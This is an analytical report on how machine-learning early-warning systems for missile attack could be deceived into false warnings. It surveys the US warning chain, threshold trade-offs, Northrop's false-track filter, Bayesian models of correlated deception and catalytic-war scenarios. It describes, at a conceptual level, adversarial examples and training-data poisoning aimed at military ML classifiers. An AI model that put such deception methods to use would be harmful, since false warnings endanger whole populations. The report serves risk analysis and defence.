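# Spoofing, Sensor Deception and False Warning in AI-Enabled Military Early-Warning Systems

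## How warning systems work and what machine learning does in them

An early-warning system consists of the sensors, computers and people that detect a possible attack by missiles or aircraft and report it to commanders. The United States built its first system against long-range missiles around 1960, with a chain of very large ground radars. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, those radars gave commanders fifteen minutes' notice of an attack. Satellites that detect the heat of a rocket engine joined them in the early 1970s. Together, the radars and satellites made launch on warning practical. Under this new policy, a country retaliates after its sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land.

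The danger in that policy is a false warning, a report of an attack when none is under way, whatever the cause. An American president's launch order goes out within minutes, and Lewis points out in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that nobody can cancel it if the alarm turns out to be false. Armed forces now want to use machine learning, software that derives its own rules from examples, to filter and combine sensor data. An enemy, or a third party that would benefit from a war between others, might be able to cause a false warning in such a system through sensor deception, which is any deliberate act that makes a sensor or its software report something untrue. Nobody has publicly documented a machine-learning missile-warning system producing a false attack warning in this way. To judge whether it could happen, we first need to know what these systems do and where they use machine learning.

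### One missile, thirty minutes

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out, minute by minute, how the United States would respond to a ballistic missile fired from Russia. Bruce Blair was a former missile launch officer who campaigned for decades against keeping missiles on high alert. His timeline covers the most hurried case, in which the president decides to fire back before the first warhead arrives.

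| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust and sends the data to several warning centres |
| 4 | Warning crews must report no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America |
| 4 to 9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
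| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missile in mid-flight and crews confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates, may consult others, and decides |
| 17 to 22 | The Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order; launch crews authenticate it |
| 22 to 27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

A missile of this kind burns its engines for four to seven minutes and then coasts, much cooler, towards its target, so a satellite's infrared sensor has to detect it while the exhaust is hot. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the $35 Billion Plan to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space* reports that American warning satellites have operated since 1970 from about 22,000 miles up, where each one keeps the same part of the globe in view and detects plumes against the background of the Earth. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era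 Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the US Space Force retired the last two satellites of the original design, the Defense Support Program, in September 2026. Their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), remains in service, and the Pentagon plans to add at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit. People or software will have to sort the data from all these satellites.

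An early-warning satellite sends down something closer to a stream of brightness readings than a picture of a missile. Most of the readings come from sunlit cloud, warm ground, fires and the sensor's own noise. The software discards readings below a set threshold and counts those above it as detections. It then tries to join successive detections into a track, a series that it attributes to one moving object. The next step is classification, which means judging what the object is. Motion helps distinguish a rocket, which climbs and speeds up, from a forest fire, which stays where it is. Burn time helps distinguish one type of rocket from another.

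Engineers traditionally wrote the rules for such judgements by hand. In the most common form of machine learning, they instead supply examples labelled with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers inside the model until its outputs match those answers. This process is called training, and running the finished model on new data is called inference. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, points out that a model trained this way learns statistical regularities rather than causes, and that people usually cannot work out why it gave a particular answer by inspecting its internal numbers.

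Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into a single picture or judgment. For a long-range missile, the second sensor is radar, which sends out radio pulses and times the echoes. The long-range American warning radars are in Alaska, Greenland and Britain. They cannot detect a missile below the horizon, so they contribute no data until about the tenth minute of its flight.

People then assess the warning. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study that Congress ordered from the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes three checks. Analysts weigh the data against the apparent size of the attack and the state of international relations. The warning must satisfy dual phenomenology, the rule that two sensors working on different physical principles must agree before an attack is treated as confirmed. A conference also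 brings in any other independent information available.

Software already does some of the reporting at this stage. In March 2026, DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission* profiled an operator who beat an automated missile-reporting task every time in both speed and accuracy. The profile is weak evidence about the software, because it gives no figures and DVIDS is the US military's own publicity service, but it describes a crew member working alongside the automation rather than only passing along its output.

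In Blair's timeline, the crews give their first confidence report, and may already have the president on the line, before any radar has picked up the missile. At that point they have only infrared data and whatever else they know about the world. The two-sensor rule applies to the later judgement that an attack is real. A false infrared track could therefore start the process, but under the rule it should not be enough on its own to confirm an attack.

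Analysts disagree about how much time the president would have. Blair's timeline leaves up to seven minutes for updates and deliberation. Lewis subtracts the time officers need to establish that an attack is under way and arrives at two or three minutes at best. Chambers and colleagues reject the idea that a warning leads automatically to nuclear retaliation. They argue that a president can wait, ask for more information or decline to launch, but concede that one who feared losing the missiles or the means of commanding them would feel pressure to decide within minutes.

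### The detection threshold

The threshold determines which mistakes the system makes. A false positive reports a threat that is absent, and a false negative misses one that is present. Suppose a satellite passes over 100 real launches and 100,000 harmless flashes in one year, and the software gives each a brightness score. The scores for harmless flashes follow a bell curve centered on 0, and those for launches follow one centered on 4. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so some flashes score as high as some launches.

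| Threshold | Launches caught (of 100) | Launches missed | False positives (of 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 3 |
| 3 | 84 | 16 | 135 |
| 2 | 98 | 2 | 2,275 |

Lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 catches 34 more launches but adds 132 false positives. Lowering it again to 2 catches another 14 launches but adds 2,140 false positives. No setting removes both kinds of error, because the two groups overlap. A sharper sensor, a second look, a different kind of sensor, or software that uses speed and altitude as well as brightness can help by separating the groups more clearly.

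These figures are invented, but the real American system evidently sits near the bottom of the table. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an article from the Space Force's procurement arm, reports more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, which implies five or six real events a month. A "false alarm" here is a track that turns out not to be a missile. Crews dismiss nearly all of these at their consoles without alerting anyone senior, so a false alarm in this sense is far less serious than a false warning that reaches a president. One would expect this ratio from a service that fears a missed attack most and accepts extra work for its operators to avoid one.

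A low threshold lets a deceiver get a weaker fake into the system, but the fake will arrive among thousands of other false tracks, and the people who see it will expect nearly every track to be false.

### Where falsehood can enter

An attacker can deceive a warning system at five points: the scene in front of the sensor, the signal that reaches the sensor, the data link that carries its output, the training data of any machine-learning software, and the written reports that people and machines read alongside the sensor data.

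A sensor that works perfectly can still mislead if something in the scene resembles a missile. Albon notes that the Defense Support Program satellites detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions as well as rockets. An adversary can also create this resemblance deliberately with a decoy, a physical object built to produce the same sensor readings as a threat. Deceiving an infrared satellite this way would be difficult because the decoy would have to burn and move like a large rocket, and using a real rocket may well be the cheapest way to do that.

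Radar is more exposed to false signals because it detects objects by their echoes, which a suitable transmitter can imitate. Spoofing is a form of sensor deception that uses counterfeit signals the receiver accepts as real. Jamming instead drowns the real signal in noise, which blinds the receiver but does not give it specific false information. Several states work on both. In *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Department of Defense expects China to put jammers in space, including "spoofers" for satellite navigation, although those would target navigation receivers, not warning radars.

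Machine learning can also expose a warning system to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by calculation so that a model misclassifies them. An attacker might add a pattern to an object's surface or slightly change a transmitted waveform, and a person looking at the same data might notice nothing odd.

Sensor data pass through relay stations, networks and processors, and false information can enter there without fooling a sensor. Chambers and colleagues cite two accidental cases, a test scenario that entered the live American warning system in 1979 and a faulty computer chip that made the system display a Soviet attack in 1980. They also raise a newer worry, that a third party might hack the system and inject false information on purpose.

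Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model is trained on, or the data it later consults, to change its output. The obvious method is to break into the archive, but there may be a slower one that needs no break-in. A model trained on operational records learns partly from what other countries choose to launch in view of the satellites, so an adversary could try to shape those records over time through its own launches. Outsiders cannot tell how well this would work against a real warning system, because it would depend on how the operators label and select their examples.

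The written report is the least technical of the five. Analysts judge a track partly by the international situation, so a planted intelligence report that an enemy is dispersing its missiles would make an ambiguous track look more credible. A language model's inaccurate summary could have the same effect without any enemy involvement.

Something can go wrong at any of these places by accident or through a deliberate attack. An attacker can deceive the system from outside or break into it. Spoofing and decoys send false data in through the sensor without altering the computers, whereas computer intrusion changes the data or software inside. The defences against the two barely overlap. Encryption and access controls protect a data link but do nothing about a counterfeit radar echo. A second sensor may expose the counterfeit echo, but it is little use if an intruder can write to the computer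 that combines the data from both sensors.

Chambers and colleagues list human error, technical malfunction and hacking as possible causes of a false alarm, but not deception of the sensors from outside. They judge the chance of a massive American missile strike against a non-existent threat to be extremely low, partly because officers identified every past false warning before a president had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That record is less reassuring about deliberate deception than about accidents, because both historical cases that Chambers and colleagues cite were accidents, and a deceiver who has studied the checks can design a false signal to get past them.

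### Northrop Grumman's filter for false tracks

The best-documented attempt to use machine learning in missile warning is a filter for false tracks. In 2022 a team under Anita McCorvey at Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, won an internal competition with a proposal called False Track Reduction using Machine Learning. The prize covered $3 million of the $5.4 million budget, and the defence contractor Northrop Grumman took on development for SBIRS.

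Raising the threshold would reduce false tracks but miss real launches, so the software leaves it unchanged. Instead, it uses dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, to classify the track as real or false in real time. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* page says the software was trained on SBIRS's archive of past tracks, both real and false. John Stengel, who directs the part of the company responsible for the software, told Defense News in January 2024 that it was needed because "as sensors get more sensitive, the more false tracks we get."

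A proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks found, according to Sodders, that the software could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding any real events. Northrop's page puts the reduction at 70%. Keeping every real event matters more than the size of the reduction, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. If the sample had the same mix as daily operations, it contained only 80 or 90 real events. Missing none of 83 events, for example, is statistically compatible with a true miss rate as high as 3.5%, or about one launch in 28. The study may well have used a higher proportion of real events, which would make the result stronger. None of the public descriptions mentions a test against tracks designed to fool the software.

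The accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the software flags as probably false. Sodders describes a reduction in the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that some tracks never reach the screen. Stengel described a system that would mark a track as probably not a missile but still show it to the operator, who would decide. A software error could hide a real launch in the first design, while in the second the operator can catch the error unless automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, leads them to miss it.

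A filter like this can't cause a false warning by itself, because it creates no tracks and can only fail to remove a false one that came from elsewhere. But if it removes four in five false tracks and keeps every real one, crews see about 240 false tracks for each real event instead of 1,200, and an average track on the screen is about five times as likely to be a missile. Crews would be right to take the remaining tracks more seriously, but that means they would also take a fake more seriously if it got through the filter.

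Stengel said that when a country modifies a weapon or fields a new one, developers have to add it to the system's training scenarios. Until they do, the model has to classify the new missile by its similarity to older ones. The more likely error in that case is a false negative, in which the system misses a real missile, rather than a false warning of attack.

It is unclear whether the filter is in use. The Space Force expected to accept it for operations by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 (January to March 2025), and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also reported that it would go into the SBIRS ground stations that year. No announcement of its acceptance has appeared. In March 2025 Northrop's page still called it a "concept". The SBIRS upgrade that Space Systems Command accepted in April 2025 consisted of mobile ground stations.

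A larger delivery followed on 23 September 2025. Space Operations Command announced that the squadron that runs the satellites' warning mission had accepted new software for processing infrared data under a programme called FORGE. Space Systems Command named a different company, SciTec, as the software's developer. Neither announcement mentions False Track Reduction or machine learning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, November 2026) described the existing American warning systems as semi-automated and still relied on the January 2024 news report for Northrop's project.

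Those facts have at least three possible explanations: the Space Force installed the filter without announcing it, included the idea in the new ground system, or dropped it. The public record does not show which is correct, so an argument that treats the filter as part of today's American warning system relies on an unconfirmed assumption.

Smaller projects show the same pattern, and their outcomes are even harder to trace. Inknowvation, a database of government awards to small businesses, lists a 2020 project for the Missile Defense Agency in which a contractor built prototype algorithms to screen harmless objects and signals out of missile-defence radar data. The first phase showed only that the approach was feasible on a substitute problem. HigherGov's *Next Generation OPIR*, a summary of the Space Force's budget, includes work on fusing SBIRS data with data from newer infrared satellites,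 using automation and machine learning to keep operators' workload manageable.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's request for a fusion tool

Northrop's filter sorts tracks from one family of satellites, but the Pentagon has since asked for something much broader. In a request titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military, asks companies for proposals by 24 September 2026. It wants software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of threats from space and missiles. The software should also find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone" and attribute events to particular actors or weapons.

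The unit requires data to appear on the display within five seconds of arrival, and would prefer two. That limit applies only to processing. In Blair's timeline, the crews have about three minutes between the satellite's detection and their first confidence report. A tool this fast could in principle give people more of those minutes to check the data, but it could equally lead commanders to expect the crews' report sooner. Either outcome is consistent with the request, which includes both displays for human operators and direct machine-to-machine connections that can drive "automated command-and-control (C2) workflows".

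The alerts are to carry confidence scores and to work whether an analyst takes part in each decision, a person supervises and can step in, or the process runs automatically. The unit also requires transparent reasoning and a record of where each piece of data came from. That record would be valuable against deception, since an analyst could use it to check whether five agreeing indications come from five sources or from one. It is less certain that any supplier can provide usefully transparent reasoning, because analysts can learn little from a model's internal numbers.

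A tool of this kind is exposed to nearly all of the five openings. It takes in sensor data, including anything false in the scene or the signal, and it depends on many data links. It also processes written reports, so a planted report would enter the same calculation as a radar track. The request also calls for suppliers to capture the tool's analytics for use in training models, so an error that is accepted now could become training data for a later version.

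Fusion protects against some deception because a fake that fools one sensor will usually disagree with the others, and software can notice the disagreement faster than a person can. It does not help when the false data are consistent with one another. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* uses the 1979 incident to argue this. A realistic training tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so an AI system that combined all the warning data "would almost certainly" have taken the tape for an attack. Detecting the mistake required somebody who could look outside the sensor data. This is a thought experiment, and a tool that properly checked where its data came from might have caught the tape, but the argument correctly shows that agreement among inputs is evidence only to the extent that the inputs are independent.

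This project supports only limited conclusions, because it is a request with no known finished product and it does not mention the nuclear warning chain. Defense News, reporting on it in September 2026, described it in the context of wartime missile defence, where operators with too few interceptors have to choose quickly what to shoot at. The output might feed the assessment that reaches a president, or it might go only to air-defence crews and satellite operators.

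### Russia, China and what remains secret

China is building a warning chain much like the American one. According to the US Department of Defense, China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes, close to the American timeline. Large ground radars can then corroborate the alert. The department says that China is probably working towards an "early warning counterstrike", similar to launch on warning, and has likely loaded more than 100 silos with missiles meant to support it. These are a rival's estimates, qualified with "probably" and "likely". A false warning can do more harm when a country plans to counterstrike on early warning than when it plans to absorb a first strike and retaliate later.

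Russia has had such systems for far longer and, according to one analysis, has less time to use them. In *Route To Armageddon*, Postol (2022) argued from the orbits of Russia's newest warning satellites that they still look towards the edge of the Earth rather than straight down, which limits how much of the globe they can watch. He estimated that Russian radars would give seven to eight minutes' warning of a missile fired from an American submarine, and that Russian leaders have a third to a quarter of the warning time that American leaders have. Postol is an outside physicist working from public orbital data, and Russian officials know things about the satellites that he does not. If he is roughly right, a Russian crew would have to accept or dismiss a suspicious radar track in less time than Blair's timeline gives an American president to be briefed and decide.

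Neither the Department of Defense's account of Chinese warning systems nor Postol's account of Russian ones mentions machine learning. Chinese engineers publish research on sensor fusion, but publishing a method does not prove that anyone has installed it. American work is better documented, mainly because the US services hold competitions, publish requests to industry and issue press releases, but the public record does not extend to operational use. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* states that it is "not publicly known" how any specific nation uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command and control.

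One outside assessment suggests that there may be little secret use of AI in American nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, wrote in June that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to its use in planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. The progress they named was in the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems, which concerns intrusion into the data links, not the judgement of whether a track is a missile.

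## What probability and game theory say about false warning

A warning crew that sees an alarm has to judge how likely it is that an attack has begun. That likelihood depends on how accurate the sensor is, how rare attacks are, and what else could have set off the alarm, including deliberate deception.

### Bayes' rule and two sensors

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. A stands for an attack, N for no attack and E for the evidence, here an alarm. The vertical bar means "given", so P(A|E) is the probability of an attack given the alarm.

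P(A|E) = P(E|A) × P(A) ÷ P(E)

P(N|E) = P(E|N) × P(N) ÷ P(E)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(E), the overall probability of an alarm, and leaves the rule in its odds form:

P(A|E) ÷ P(N|E) = [P(A) ÷ P(N)] × [P(E|A) ÷ P(E|N)]

The odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds before it (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely the alarm is during an attack than at other times.

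The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that in any given hour the prior odds of an attack are one to a million. A satellite and a radar each detect a real attack with probability 0.99 and give a false positive with probability 0.001, so each has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990. After one alarm the odds are 990 to a million, which is a probability of about 0.1%. If the other sensor also raises an alarm, the odds multiply by 990 again, to 980,100 to a million, and the probability of an attack rises to about 50%.

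In a million hours, or about 114 years, we would expect one attack, about 1,000 false positives from each sensor, and one hour in which both sensors gave a false positive by coincidence. A single alarm is therefore almost certainly false, but when both sensors give an alarm in the same hour, an attack is about as likely as a coincidence.

Nobody knows the real probabilities. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* (Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, 1995) acknowledges that there may be so little evidence for them that the figures are "fuzzy", and asks how much that fuzziness should matter to a decision with such high stakes. The example still shows how the answer changes when one assumption changes.

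### One deceiver, two alarms

Multiplying by 990 a second time is correct only if the sensors' errors are independent, meaning that a false positive from one does not make a false positive from the other more likely. Astronomers use the same arithmetic to announce supernovae. *SNEWS*, a paper on their detector network, calculates that each detector can raise a false alarm once a week and the network will still average less than one false announcement a century, provided that two detectors must agree within ten seconds and no more than three are running. This calculation assumes that false alarms are uncorrelated, and the astronomers were checking for correlated ones even though nobody was trying to deceive them.

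Missile warning is also vulnerable to shared failures. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018) summarises Ashton Carter's 1987 analysis of errors in nuclear command systems, which found that redundant sensors were very unlikely to give false reports at the same time unless they shared a way of failing.

A deceiver who can fool both sensors is a shared cause of this kind. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each hour that someone makes both sensors report an attack. The probability of a double alarm without an attack is now 0.00001 for deception plus 0.000001 for coincidence, or 0.000011. The likelihood ratio for a double alarm falls from 980,100 to about 89,100, and the probability of an attack given a double alarm falls from 50% to about 8%. In a million hours there would be one attack, one coincidence and ten deceptions, so about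 one double alarm in twelve would be real.

That deception rate is probably far too high, because it implies a successful deception about every eleven years and none is on the public record. But even if a deceiver fooled both sensors only once in 114 years, the chance that a double alarm meant an attack would fall from 50% to 33%.

Adding a third sensor helps only if the deceiver cannot fool it. At the original deception rate, a third alarm raises the probability of attack from 8% to 99% if the deceiver cannot fool the third sensor, but only to 9% if the deceiver controls that sensor too. Sensors can also lose their independence without anyone noticing if one machine-learning classifier processes both the satellite and radar data.

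Engineers often assume independence because it makes the mathematics manageable. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a method for identifying which of a machine's sensors an attacker has corrupted. It assumes that attacks on different sensors are independent, arguing that a powerful attacker could target any sensor. That seems to me to count against the assumption, since an attacker who can reach any sensor can reach several at once and has good reason to make their readings agree.

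### The same alarms in a crisis

If a crisis raises the prior odds of attack to one in a thousand, a single alarm implies about a 50% chance of attack, up from 0.1% in calm times. The table shows the chance of attack after a double alarm under different assumptions about deception.

| Prior odds of attack | Chance per hour that a deceiver fools both sensors | Probability of attack after both alarms |
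|---|---|---|
| One in a million (calm) | None | 49.5% |
| One in a million (calm) | 1 in 100,000 | 8.2% |
| One in a thousand (crisis) | None | 99.9% |
| One in a thousand (crisis) | 1 in 100,000 | 98.9% |
| One in a thousand (crisis) | 1 in 1,000 | 49.5% |
| One in a thousand (crisis) | 1 in 100 | 8.9% |

A crisis makes a double alarm very convincing if deception stays as rare as before, but it also gives deceivers more reason to act. When deception is much more likely than coincidence, the odds of an attack after a double alarm are roughly the chance of an attack divided by the chance of a deception. If the crisis multiplies both chances by a thousand, as in the last row, a double alarm is hardly more credible than in calm times. Commanders who adjusted for the higher chance of attack but not of deception would be 99% sure of an attack when they should be 9% sure.

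American practice once formally counted the crisis itself as evidence of an attack. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes a 1993 book in which Blair wrote that NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two of the three justified a high-confidence report, so alarming intelligence plus one false alarm could have been enough. The invented figures happen to agree with this rule, because intelligence that raises the odds of an attack a thousandfold has almost the same effect as one sensor's alarm, which raises them 990-fold. Under the rule, a deceiver who planted a convincing intelligence report would supply one of the two required indications without interfering with a sensor.

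The decision to launch depends on the harm each mistake would cause as well as the probability of an attack. Let M be the harm of launching at a country that has not attacked, and W the harm of waiting when the attack is real. Launching causes less expected harm than waiting only if the odds of a real attack exceed M ÷ W. A leader who thinks a mistaken launch would be 100 times as harmful as waiting during a real attack therefore needs odds above 100 to 1. In the crisis example, two independent alarms give odds of 980 to 1, well above that threshold, but a 1-in-100,000 chance of deception cuts them to 89 to 1, below it. The difference is easy to miss when the odds are displayed as probabilities of 99.9% and 98.9%.

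W depends largely on how many weapons would survive the attack. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four American response policies, from launching after impact to launching on warning. For each, they calculated the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that the country would be unable to respond. They called their analysis of how many forces would survive very crude. Waiting also leaves less time to respond. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) applies a Bayesian model to the weeks before Pearl Harbor. It treats the timing of a warning as a balance between the risk of a false alert and the risk of a missed one, with enough time left for the planned response.

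### Models of inadvertent nuclear war

Several researchers have tried to replace invented figures with historical ones. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler estimated the annual probability of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They define such a war as one in which a country mistakenly concludes it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack.

The researchers built a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a disaster through the combinations of events that could cause it. Probabilities multiply where several things must all go wrong, and rates add where any one of several routes is enough. In the model, false alarms arrive at random at a constant average rate. The American system handles them at three levels. One sensor's indication prompts a Missile Display Conference, corroboration by another kind of sensor leads to a Threat Assessment Conference,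 and a serious enough assessment leads to a Missile Attack Conference with the president. The researchers assumed that Russian procedures were roughly equivalent, and that in a crisis a single-sensor alarm could go straight to the top level if crews could not explain it in time.

An alarm is more likely to remain unexplained when leaders have less time to decide. If crews take y minutes on average to explain an alarm, the chance in the model that it remains unexplained after w minutes is e^(−w/y). With an average of 3.5 minutes, 75% of alarms remain unexplained after one minute and about 1% after 16 minutes. In the model, a Russian leader typically has 16 minutes to decide about apparent land-based missiles, but less than a minute to decide about an apparent launch from a nearby American submarine.

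Some of the inputs come from records, but others are close to pure guesses:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sensor alarms | 43 to 255 a year | US records, 1977 to 1983 |
| Alarms corroborated by another sensor | 0 or 2 a year | US records, 1977 to 1983 |
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years, mostly from the Cold War |
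| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that a leader launches on a top-level false warning in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100%, all equally likely | No cases |
| The same chance in calm times | One in three on average | One case, a Norwegian research rocket in 1995 |

The one-in-three figure comes from applying Bayes' rule to a single case, so it provides very little information about how presidents behave. If every probability of launch is equally credible at the start, and leaders then decline to launch in all n cases, the average estimate of that probability is 1 ÷ (n + 2), which is one in three when n is 1.

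Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from these ranges. When they allowed for a mistaken launch in calm times as well as in crises, the mean annual probability of inadvertent war was 2% and the median 0.9%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. When they allowed it only in crises, the mean was 1% and the median 0.3%, with a 90% interval from 0.001% to 5%, a 5,000-fold range.

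Much of the model's result comes from guessed inputs. The average chance of a crisis in the model is about 2.7% a year, and the average chance of a launch in response to a top-level false warning during one is 50%. Multiplying the two gives 1.3%, close to the 1% mean for crises alone. History is a weak check, because 37 years without an inadvertent war rule out only annual probabilities above about 8% at the usual 95% level. The paper advises giving less weight to specific outputs than to ranges and trends.

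The comparisons between policies are more useful because they depend less on the guesses about leaders. If both countries kept their submarines far enough from each other's coasts that their missiles gave as much warning as land-based ones, the median probability would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%, or from 0.3% to 0.03% in the crisis-only version. The probability falls because crews have more time to explain alarms, and the same benefit would presumably apply to planted alarms if crews could expose them the same way.

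Other estimates are similar. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, calculated that under a launch-on-warning policy about half of lengthy crises would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack, but they did not estimate how often crises occur. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds*, put the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50%, or slightly over 1% a year, but he included deliberate escalation and conventional wars that turn nuclear. Martin Hellman, an engineer who works on nuclear risk, also arrived at about 1% a year from all causes. This agreement is weak evidence because the estimates, like the two sensors, are not independent. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman and their alarm data and decision times largely from the model of Wallace and colleagues.

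For deliberate deception, the model's most important assumption is that false alarms occur at random times. Its only deliberate trigger is a nuclear terrorist attack, and it treats the timing of that as random too. On the model's average figures, the two countries are in crisis for about one hour in 600, so a randomly timed event has about a 1 in 600 chance of happening during a crisis, whereas a deceiver could wait for one. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that terrorists might time an attack for a crisis or try to create one, and that ignoring this could make their estimate too low.

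### Why a state might fake an attack

An obvious objection is that a state that fakes its own attack on a nuclear power risks a real nuclear strike in return. Andrew Futter, who studies nuclear weapons at the University of Leicester, points out in *Risky Business*, an NTI interview, that the most sophisticated hackers work for states and that it is hard to see why a state would want to cause a launch. He thinks states are much more likely to try to stop an opponent's nuclear systems from working.

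A simple calculation supports him. Let G be what the deceiver gains if the victim does not launch, L what it loses if the victim does, and q the probability of a launch. Deception has a positive expected value only if (1 − q) × G is greater than q × L. If the loss would be a million times the gain, q has to be below about one in a million, and no government could be that sure the victim would not launch. I find this a close to decisive argument against faking a full-scale attack in one's own name.

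It is much weaker against smaller deceptions, where the deceiver doesn't want the warning to reach a president. A state might probe a defender by planting a brief or ambiguous track and watching which radars switch on, how quickly aircraft take off and who starts transmitting. That information would be valuable in a later war.

A deceiver might also try to exhaust the defender. This seems more likely to work against air defences, which have to send up aircraft or use up interceptors, than against satellite warning crews. The American crews already dismiss false tracks routinely, so a deceiver would have to plant very many convincing ones to add much to their work.

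An attacker could gain more by desensitising the defender. If repeated fakes raise each sensor's false-positive rate from 0.001 to 0.01, the likelihood ratio falls from 990 to 99, and a single alarm in the crisis example implies a 9% chance of attack instead of 50%. The defender would then be slower to believe an alarm about a real attack. The tactic could also backfire, because defenders who suspect that the fakes are preparation for war will raise their prior odds of attack. A tenfold increase in those odds would cancel the attacker's gain.

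All three motives come from strategic reasoning, and nobody outside the governments concerned knows how often anyone acts on them against missile-warning sensors. Still, they show that a rational state could have reasons to create false positives without wanting war. The danger is that it might misjudge q. In a crisis, a planted track that crews would dismiss in quieter times could combine with other intelligence to produce a high-confidence warning, and the deceiver cannot see what other intelligence the defender is weighing.

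A state might also use spoofing as a form of brinkmanship, deliberately raising the danger of a war that neither side wants in order to make the other back down. Spoofing is badly suited to this because the opponent must mistake the false signal for a real attack, while brinkmanship requires the opponent to know who is raising the risk and be able to stop it by giving way.

Even if states prefer to disable systems, as Futter predicts, they could cause a false warning while trying only to blind a sensor. According to Blair, NORAD took the threat of sabotage and jamming seriously enough to treat an unexplained sensor outage in a nuclear crisis as a positive indication of attack. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, note that many satellites and intelligence systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An attacker might disable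 one to win a conventional battle without knowing that it has a nuclear role, and the victim might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming.

### Third parties and catalytic war

The calculation changes if the victim would strike a country other than the deceiver. A catalytic nuclear war is one that a third party deliberately provokes between two nuclear powers. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction without being changed by it. During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

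Most of the loss L now falls on others. The third party's main risks are exposure and the war's effects on the rest of the world. The second risk weakens the chemical analogy, because a large nuclear war could reduce food production for years, and few governments could expect to come through it unharmed. A third party that wants a crisis, a broken alliance or a limited war has a motive that is easier to understand, though it would have no reliable way to stop the escalation where it wanted. A group that does not care about survival would not need to be able to stop the escalation.

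James Johnson, a scholar of AI and nuclear strategy, has revived the idea of catalytic nuclear war. In Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, he describes a "double-sided" attack, in which a third party deceives two states and each blames the other. He concedes that attacking early-warning satellites and radars is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, but expects AI to make such attacks easier.

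Most of his scenarios bypass the sensors. In one, which also appears in Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, a third party posts false satellite images or location data suggesting that State A is moving its mobile nuclear missiles. State B cannot verify them, comes under pressure to respond and escalates. In another, State A plants a fake video of State B's commanders planning a first strike in State C's AI-assisted intelligence system. Bayes' rule helps explain why such methods could work. A fake of this kind raises the target's prior odds of an attack, and an ordinary, unplanted false alarm could then be enough to convince it that an attack is under way.

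These scenarios are invented, and Johnson acknowledges that software might expose the fake or that the two governments might talk to each other in time. He also gives two real examples of how such a scenario could begin. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had them too. The following year, American military personnel in South Korea received fake orders to evacuate. A false report can evidently draw a nuclear-armed government into a public threat, but causing a military confrontation is much harder, and neither example led to one.

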